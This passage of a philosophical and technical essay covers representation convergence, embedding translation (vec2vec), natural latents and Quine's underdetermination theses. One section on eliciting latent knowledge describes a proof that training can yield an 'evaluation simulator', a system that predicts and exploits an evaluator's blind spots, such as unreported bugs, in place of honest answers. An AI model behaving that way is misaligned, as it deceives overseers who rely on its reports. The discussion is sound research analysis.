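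*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is still no consensus on what the networks are supposed to converge to. It adds that similarity cannot depend only on the networks, since a representation also depends on the data used for the comparison. For example, using a larger collection of data can change the measured similarity.

### What the similarity says about latents

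A vision model computes its representation from the image alone, and a language model computes its own from the caption alone. Anything that each representation determines by itself is therefore a function of the image and a function of the caption, which makes it a redund. The presence of a car is approximately a redund for many pairs of images and captions, but the car's pose is one only if the caption gives it. So the theory of natural latents gives a reason to expect the models to agree more on broad categories than on detail.

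Missing detail doesn't fully explain the low similarity. Koepke and colleagues gave language models captions of up to 500 words and found that their similarity to vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. That match was 51–58% of the match between good vision models on a measure that compares the full ranking of distances, and 83–92% on CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items. Two networks can contain the same information but arrange it differently, just as swirling Alice's ability factors preserves their content but changes which people are neighbours. So we can't conclude from a low score that a latent is missing, or tell from a high score which latent is present.

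*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection from the philosophy of mind, called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state responds to horses and also to cows at dusk. Correlations alone don't settle whether it represents horses and responds to the cows by mistake, or represents "horses or cows at dusk" and makes no mistake. This would remain unsettled even if two networks shared the state.

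These comparisons also do not meet the theorems' main assumption, that the models agree on observables. A vision model and a language model, for example, predict different things. The nearest-neighbour studies show only that representations are similar, whereas the experiments of Roeder, Nielsen and their colleagues bear directly on the linear theorem because they also compare predictions.

To test natural latents directly, researchers would choose two networks with nearly the same predictions and divide the observables into parts. In each network, they would look for activity that mediates between the parts and measure how well each part alone determines it. They could then check whether one network's activity determines the other's to within the theorem's error bound. Huh, Gröger, Koepke, You and their colleagues measured neither mediation nor redundancy errors. Kirchner's condensation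 scores are closer to such a test, but they cover only single networks.

### Translating embeddings without paired examples

Even if two networks share a latent, translating between their representations may not be easy. Whether a translation exists, whether it is simple, and whether someone can find it are separate questions.

A translation between two networks' representations often exists for trivial reasons. If the first network gives every text a different representation, a translator can in principle work out which text produced a given representation and run that text through the second network. It is a stronger claim that the translation is simple. The linear theorem establishes this for the last layers of models with equal predictions, and Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which one linear map was enough to connect a vision model to a language model for describing images.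 With many paired examples, regression can usually find a linear map, but finding one without any pairs is much harder.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, attempted this with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that search engines and other programs use to compare passages. Their method, vec2vec, receives embeddings of a million passages from one model and embeddings of a million *different* passages from another. It learns translations in both directions through a shared intermediate space, subject to three main requirements:

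- A second network, trained to detect translated embeddings, should be unable to distinguish them from genuine ones.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between embeddings.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and answers from Wikipedia. For each test passage, they checked whether the translated embedding was closer to the correct embedding in the target space than to any other. In the Wikipedia and medical tests, there were 8,192 candidates. The table shows how often this succeeded for four pairs of models:

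| From → to | Wikipedia, no translation | Wikipedia, vec2vec | Tweets, vec2vec | Medical records, vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite → GTE | 0% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR → E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE → Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last pair needed no translation, and neither did 6 of the 20 pairs in the Wikipedia test. For the other 14, vec2vec succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time, although the untranslated embeddings never matched. This is much stronger evidence of shared structure than a nearest-neighbour score of 0.16. However, Jha and colleagues report the best of several training runs, because the method is unstable. The medical-record results also show that a translation that works on one kind of text can fail on another.

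Unpaired embeddings show only the shape of each model's cloud of points. If both clouds were perfectly round, every rotation of the correct translation would fit equally well, as with Alice's and Bob's ability factors. So vec2vec can succeed only if the two models' clouds share many irregularities. All the models in the table embed text, and models for different kinds of data may share far fewer irregularities. Koepke and colleagues note that attempts to match unpaired images and text have worked only in restricted settings, such as collections with 100 classes of image.

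A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), replaces vec2vec's translation networks with linear transformations. It therefore combines the second and third claims by looking for a translation that is simple and can be found without paired data.

### Training a network to report its latents

Alice might avoid searching for a translation by training Bob's network to answer questions about its latents, but she cannot check the answers against something she doesn't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and prove a limit on what training can achieve.

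In their model, a causal graph describes the environment, and the developers can observe only some of its variables. For example, an AI system might receive weather reports that give the temperature, rainfall and wind but not the sunshine. The system answers questions about the weather, and an evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess.

A system's answer is **honest** if it is the value with the highest probability under the system's own model. A system is an **evaluation simulator** if it gives the answers the evaluator would consider most probable. A system is **robustly capable** if its choices maximize expected reward under every change to the environment's probabilities in the relevant set.

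Suppose developers use an engineer's assessments to train a system to judge whether code is correct. If the engineer always misses a certain kind of bug, a system that reports those bugs earns less reward than one that predicts the engineer's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that when a system can learn the evaluator's errors during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator.

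Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, the engineer might judge every training example correctly but miss subtler bugs in harder code. An honest system and an evaluation simulator can then give identical answers throughout training and receive the same reward. If the training method is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce either one.

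The theorem shows that such a method can't be guaranteed to produce an honest system, but it doesn't show how likely failure is. The assumption of indifference is also strong. Neural networks reach some solutions more readily than others, and Huh and colleagues argue that they favour simple ones. If honest reporting were simpler to learn than predicting an evaluator, training might usually produce it, but the theorem doesn't show which is simpler. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that choose between the two systems by examining a network's internal activity, though those methods would first have to locate the right latent.

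Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system have the same set of variables, that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. They therefore don't cover the case where Bob's model has no variable corresponding to Alice's question. They show that Alice may fail to get honest answers even when Bob has the same latent variables as she does.

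## What the results mean for the underdetermination of theory and translation

Alice and Bob can agree on every prediction and still explain their observations differently. Quine thought that such agreement leaves open both which scientific theory is true and what another person's words mean. The theorems limit his claim about theories more than his claim about meaning.

### Quine's two theses

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, defended the view that physical theories can contradict each other and still agree about every possible observation. This is a much stronger claim than that present evidence leaves several theories open. In *The Underdetermination of Theory by Data* (Newton-Smith and Lukes, 1978), Newton-Smith quotes an earlier statement by Quine that covers observable events at all places and times, whether or not anyone observes them.

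The thesis also differs from the problem of what to blame when a prediction fails. Scientists derive predictions from a hypothesis together with background assumptions, so either could be at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this problem *holist* underdetermination and distinguishes it from *contrastive* underdetermination, which concerns rival theories.

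Some theories that seem to conflict are the same theory in different words. Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, mentions two geometries of the surface of a sphere. In one, straight lines always meet, while in the other, a sphere has no straight lines. The conflict disappears if we read "straight line" in the first geometry as "great circle".

Henri Poincaré's example is harder. In one theory, space is infinite and rigid bodies keep their size. In the other, space is a finite sphere and bodies shrink as they move away from its centre. Rulers shrink too, so no measurement can distinguish the theories. But the second theory requires space to have a centre, and the first has no corresponding term.

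Bergström explains in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory* that Quine's thesis concerns pairs of this second kind, where no sentence-by-sentence reinterpretation converts one theory into the other. Quine conjectured that our total theory of the world has such a rival, but did not claim this for every smaller theory.

The other thesis is about language. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) first imagines two people who would respond in the same words to every possible stimulation, yet mean very different things by many of those words. Because a critic could object that the two don't really differ in meaning, Quine restates the idea in terms of translation. Two manuals for translating a language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, yet give conflicting translations of countless sentences.

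In Quine's best-known example, a rabbit runs past and a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai". A linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations. The linguist can learn this way that the same stimulations prompt assent to both sentences, but not whether the word *gavagai* refers to rabbits, to brief stages of rabbits or to parts still attached to rabbits, because all three are always present together.

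Quine thought translation would remain indeterminate even if we settled on one theory of the world. He also thought this indeterminacy differed in kind from the underdetermination of physics. He was prepared to believe that physical reality goes beyond anything humans can find out, but he held that a translation can be right or wrong only about how people are disposed to behave.

### Which thesis the theorems touch

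Quine's *Pursuit of Truth* calls two theories empirically equivalent if every observation counts equally for or against both. In Bayesian terms, both theories give every observation the same probability, so no observation changes the odds between them. Agreement on observables is therefore a precise version of Quine's condition. A preference for simpler theories can affect only the odds the agent starts with.

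Agents who agree on observables can always remove the contradictions between their theories, using a method that Quine credits to Donald Davidson. If the theories disagree about a sentence, we replace a theoretical term in it with two terms, one for each theory. For example, Alice says the chance of heads never changes, while Bob says it changes with every draw. If we call her quantity chance-A and his chance-B, both can be right, with chance-B being the expected value of chance-A given the results so far.

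Probability theory has a general version of this method. If ΛA and ΛB are the latents of two models with the same predictive distribution, the formula

P(x, λA, λB) = P(x) × P(λA | x) × P(λB | x)

defines a single model that contains both latents and keeps all the probabilities from each agent's model. Quine saw little point in such combined theories, because the extra terms predict nothing new.

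The theorems limit how far rival theories can diverge, but they don't show whether our total theory has an irreducible rival. If each rival's latents account for the connection between two parts of the observables, they all determine the common part, which is the most informative quantity that can be computed from either part alone. This constraint is modest because the common part is a function of the observables, so agents who agree on the observables must also agree on its value. A philosopher who believes only in observable things could therefore accept the theorem.

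Wentworth and Lorell suggest that speakers look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist and use words for those latents, though they add that speakers still have to work out which word goes with which latent. Their suggestion extends Quine's view that translations could diverge less for sentences with firm links to stimulation, such as "It's raining". A natural latent can provide a similar link for a quantity nobody perceives directly, such as the temperature of a gas, if speakers can infer it from either of two sets of readings.

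The results can't settle how to translate *gavagai*. "A rabbit is here" and "an attached rabbit part is here" are true in exactly the same situations, so they are the same random variable. One rabbit has many parts, but to use counting to tell the two translations apart, the linguist would first have to translate the words for "how many" and "the same". Quine argued that a suitable translation of those words could compensate for any choice about *gavagai*.

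Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn a word from only a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. This is good evidence that people divide up the world in similar ways. Quine could accept that and still deny that any fact about meaning makes "rabbit" the correct translation of *gavagai*, because his doubt concerns what words refer to, while the natural latent theorem guarantees that agents share information.

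### Looking behind the screen

Anyone who wanted to know whether Alice or Bob was right could walk behind the screen. Laudan and Leplin (1991) make a general argument of this kind against empirical equivalence. New instruments change what scientists can observe. Theories also usually yield predictions only when combined with other assumptions, which scientists add to and reject over time. Laudan and Leplin conclude that two theories can be equivalent only relative to the science of the day, and that later science may distinguish them.

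The example of the coin and the urn seems to support this. Alice and Bob agreed about the calls they would hear but disagreed about what they would see behind the screen, so finding an urn there would show that Alice was wrong about the coin.

However, she can keep most of her theory. She can say that the person draws a black ball with probability p, a hidden constant fixed before the first draw, however many black balls the urn contains. The colours drawn so far determine the urn's contents, so seeing inside adds no information. Her new theory gives the same probability as Bob's to everything they can now observe, although under it, one draw still does not affect the next.

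Laudan and Leplin concede that a theory can be revised to accommodate evidence that seemed to favour its rival. They consider two versions of Newton's mechanics, one in which the universe's centre of mass is at rest in absolute space and one in which it moves at a constant velocity. They then imagine that absolute motion creates new particles, called basons, which could be counted to find the velocity. A defender of absolute rest could reply that basons arise spontaneously. In general, if two theories are equivalent for some properties, they can be extended so that they are also equivalent for any further properties that depend on those.

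A better test of Alice's new theory would be to interfere with the urn. After one black draw, the urn contains two black balls and one white. If someone then adds ten black balls, Bob gives black a probability of 12/13 on the next draw, or about 0.92, while Alice still gives it 2/3. Alice could respond that adding the balls also replaces her constant with a new one, whose density is proportional to θ^11. Her predictions would then match Bob's again, but she could find the right density only by working out what his urn would do.

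Laudan and Leplin are right that nobody can establish equivalence by examining two theories at one time. But they don't show that a new observation will always separate the theories, and they acknowledge that this is an empirical question. Their argument is also weaker against Quine's total theories than against the coin and the urn, because if the observables already include everything that anyone could ever observe, there is nothing further to observe that could separate the theories.

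### One theory or two?

Suppose Alice measures temperature in Celsius and Bob in Fahrenheit. Their latents are isomorphic, and few people would say Alice and Bob have different theories. Quine takes the same view of cases where one theory's objects replace the other's one for one and all the predicates change to match. He regards the results as two ways of expressing a single theory.

Clark Glymour proposed a stricter test around 1970. Two theories are equivalent only if each can define the other's terms so that adding the definitions gives both the same theorems. Logicians call this having a common definitional extension. Newton-Smith uses the test to answer Michael Dummett, who had called Quine's thesis absurd because we could always attribute an apparent contradiction to an ambiguity. Newton-Smith argues that two theories with no common definitional extension differ in more than their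 use of words.

Newton-Smith's own example concerns time. Suppose all the evidence suggests that the universe passes through the exact same sequence of states again and again. In one theory, time is a line and history repeats along it forever. In the other, time is closed like a circle, so each state occurs once and lies in both its own past and its own future. People can't use their memories to decide between the theories, because memories are among the states that repeat. The first theory has a latent variable, the number of the current cycle, which affects nothing observable and doesn't exist in the second theory.

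The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* warns that there is no general guarantee that we can respond by removing surplus structure from the first theory to leave what the two have in common. The noisy copy described earlier is an exact example of how this can fail. One agent can use X1 as the latent and another can use X2, but the two latents have no informative part in common, so removing everything the models do not share also removes the explanation.

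Two models can have isomorphic latents and still be different theories. For example, the constant that guides the hand and the long-run proportion of black balls in Bob's urn determine each other, but only the constant is supposed to produce the draws. Models can also disagree about causes without using any latents, as Alice's and Bob's did about whether Rex sets off Fido. To count as one theory, two models should therefore also agree about what would happen if someone intervened.

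Requiring an exact match of terms can also be too strict. Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson developed a looser test, Morita equivalence, which lets a theory define new kinds of object from those it already has. A geometry that starts from points can then be equivalent to one that starts from lines. Condensation also gives some reason to be less strict. In the example of four points on a line, Alice's "lower or upper pair" is not a function of Bob's "inner or outer pair", but each agent can define the other's latent with the help of the half. It would be odd to count their models as different theories just because the definitions need a second latent.

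### Is structure enough?

Scientists have abandoned many successful theories. Newton-Smith mentions the pessimistic generalisation that every theory turns out to be strictly false within about two hundred years. In 1989 John Worrall proposed that the structure of such theories survives, a view he called structural realism. Augustin Fresnel thought light was a vibration in an elastic ether, and he derived equations for how much light a surface reflects and transmits at each angle. Physicists later replaced the vibrations with electric and magnetic fields but kept the equations. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure.

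The mathematician Max Newman published the main objection in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose a theory's only claim is that some unobserved things form a series of four. We can list any four things in order, and the list is a relation with the right structure, so the claim means only that at least four such things exist. Russell conceded the point.

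The same objection applies to Alice's latent. Suppose she claims only that there is some quantity, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, conditional on which the results are independent. After n draws, k of them black, Bob can produce such a quantity by having a computer pick a random number with density proportional to θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k). This number has exactly the statistical relation to the results that Alice attributes to p, but it did not exist until the draws were over. In the same way, a random-number generator can produce a latent with any statistical relation to the observables that is consistent with the predictive distribution.

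Structural realists can reply that terms for observable things keep their ordinary meaning and only theoretical terms stand for positions in a structure. Jeffrey Ketland proved in 2004 that this adds very little, because a theory read this way is true exactly when it fits the observable facts and the world contains the right number of unobserved things.

The existence of a natural latent is a more substantial claim. Most pairs of variables, including the first two results of the coin, have no informative natural latent, so Newman's complaint about triviality does not apply. But whether one exists depends entirely on the predictive distribution and the split. The claim has content because it is about the observables, but this also means we can't learn from it what lies behind them.

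### The split and the problem of grue

Newman's objection is weaker if a theory can name some of its relations instead of just describing their structure. The agreed split does this for the observables. X1 might be the reading on one instrument and X2 the reading on another, and both agents can point to the instruments. Without the split, the earlier table of two blocks is only a list of eight equally likely outcomes, with the same structure as any other such list.

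Three yes-or-no facts identify each outcome in that table: whether the block is high, whether X1 is even, and whether X2 is even. The facts are independent, and each has probability 1/2. Here are three ways to divide them:

| Split | First part | Second part | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | the block, whether X1 is even | the block, whether X2 is even | the block |
| Bob | the block, whether X1 is even | whether X1 is even, whether X2 is even | whether X1 is even |
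| Carol | the block, whether X1 is even | whether X2 is even | only a constant |

All three agents assign the same probability to every outcome, and each split determines the whole outcome. But Alice's natural latent and Bob's have zero mutual information, and Carol has no meaningful natural latent.

Bob's second part combines one fact from X1 with one from X2, which may make it seem artificial. But Bob can object to X2 for the same reason, since it combines the block from his first part with the evenness of X2 from his second. Nelson Goodman made this kind of symmetry famous in the 1950s. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date has been both green and grue, but predicting that later emeralds will be green contradicts predicting that they will be grue. "Grue" looks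 artificial because its definition mentions a date, but if we start with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it), the definition of "green" has to mention the date.

Covering an instrument is one way to break the tie. Someone who sees only the second instrument can report X2 but not Bob's second part, which also requires the first reading. This is the best defence of Wentworth and Lorell's habit of picturing X1 and X2 as separated in space or time, and it seems decisive for ordinary instruments. But it relies on a further fact about who can see what, and the agents must agree on how to describe that fact. Goodman's own answer to the puzzle was that people should prefer the words they have used successfully in past predictions. This favours "green" for us, but not for a community that had always used "grue".

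*Condensation*, Demski's review of Eisenstat's theory, accepts that dividing observations into variables "is already putting a conceptual frame on them". This is one reason Eisenstat calls his starting variables "givens" rather than observables. The division supplies the content that Newman found missing, but the agents must already share that division. This is a reasonable assumption for two people with similar eyes and ears, but less safe for agents whose sensors combine information in different ways.

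### Pictures and descriptions in the mind

Psychologists face a similar problem when they try to infer how people think from how they behave. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time people took rose steadily with the angle between the two views, by roughly a second for every 60 degrees. Some psychologists concluded that people rotate a mental picture. Others thought people store descriptions, and that a mind could rotate an object by updating its description a few degrees at a time.

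John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour could not settle whether the mind uses pictures or descriptions. A picture theory needs a process E that turns what a person sees into a mental picture, a process T that transforms the picture, and a process D that produces a response. Given a one-to-one translation f from pictures to descriptions, the rival theory's encoding process is E followed by f. Its transformation process translates a description back into a picture, applies T, and translates the result into a description. Its response process translates the description back into a picture and applies D. Each translation back undoes the one before it, so both theories predict the same responses.

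Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn criticised the argument in 1979. One objection was that the extra translations take time, so such a mind should respond more slowly. This objection is strong if we know how long each basic step takes, but otherwise a theorist can assume that the translations are fast enough to fit the data. Pylyshyn also wanted a theory to explain why people have the abilities and limits they do. The mimic has the right limits only because its inventor copied them from the other theory, much as Alice's revised constant was copied from Bob's urn.

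Anderson conceded that decisive physiological evidence could settle the matter. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can get closely comparable evidence by recording and changing the networks' internal activity.

His argument does not contradict the theorems about shared latents. Because f is one-to-one, the picture and the description contain the same information. The theorems concern that information, so they hold even though behaviour doesn't determine the format of the representation. For example, if two people forecast the even process optimally from memory, one might picture a two-coloured light and the other might recite "odd" or "even", but both must remember whether the current run of 1s is odd or even in length.

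### Which concepts survive a change of theory?

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make their concepts last. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latents that explain all the interactions between those parts. If the old concept is a natural latent over the two parts, the new latents must determine it.

The Sun's mass illustrates how this might work. In Newton's theory, it is proportional to the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun divided by the square of the planet's year. In units of the Earth's distance and year, this ratio is 1 for the Earth and about 1.001 for Jupiter. Either orbit is therefore enough to find the Sun's mass, and any theory that explains why the two orbits agree has to contain that mass in some form. Einstein replaced Newton's force with curved space-time but kept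 a quantity that plays this role. The ratio is the same whether the Sun pulls on the planets or bends the space-time around them, so the theorem doesn't require other theories to keep Newton's idea of a force.

The theorem explains some continuity in science better than structural realism does, because it identifies in advance which quantities should survive. Worrall could identify Fresnel's equations as the lasting part of Fresnel's theory only after later physicists had kept them. But the theorem's guarantee covers only the predictions that the new theory shares, and Newton could not have known which of his those would be. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than his theory can explain. With precise enough instruments, the predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity for Mercury hardly overlap, and the total variation distance between them is close to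 its maximum of 1. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that future scientists will find the old concept useful.

### Objective or only shared?

According to *Condensation*, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective because it suggests there is a universally correct way to represent the world. He thinks of concepts as *intersubjective*, meaning that agents can share them without there being one right set. Demski replies that Eisenstat's mathematics does not reflect this, because it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to isomorphism.

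The best argument for objectivity is that no one chooses a natural latent. Given the predictive distribution and the split, it either exists or does not, and agents can find the same one without communicating. Ordinary consensus, by contrast, can come from conversation. In experiments Bergström describes, people watched a stationary spot of light in a dark room. The spot seemed to move, and each person saw a different movement, but their judgments soon converged on a group norm when they described it to one another.

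Eisenstat's view is stronger on what the agents start with. The probabilities are the agents' own. For example, temperature makes distant chunks of gas independent for a human observer, but not for an observer with unlimited computing power. The split, or the list of givens, also depends on what the agents can observe and what they want to know. Even with the same givens, two good models of a random walk may match only in that a few latents in one correspond to a single latent in the other.

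Two agents can also share a latent because they share a mistake. Suppose two astrologers are both certain that the horoscopes in two newspapers always agree about whether tomorrow is a lucky day, and are otherwise unrelated. "Lucky day" is then a natural latent for both astrologers, even if the columnists have never agreed about anything. Reading the newspapers would correct the astrologers' predictions, and "lucky day" would no longer be a natural latent for them. A natural latent is objective to the extent that the predictions behind it are accurate and the split of the observations into parts comes from the world. The theorems assume that the agents agree on the predictions and the split, but they cannot establish that the predictions are accurate or that the split comes from the world.

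Quine wavered between two answers to a similar question about rival theories of the world that are equally simple and fit the evidence equally well. On the *sectarian* answer, we treat our own theory as true and the other's special terms as meaningless, at least until we switch to using the other. On the *ecumenical* answer, both are true. He came to think this was largely a question of words and that the rivals describe the same world. He compared them to two ways of finding the diameter of an impenetrable sphere. One person uses calipers, and another runs a tape measure around the sphere and divides by π. Each measurement alone gives the diameter, so the diameter is a redund. People who use either method must agree about it, though neither method shows what is inside the sphere.
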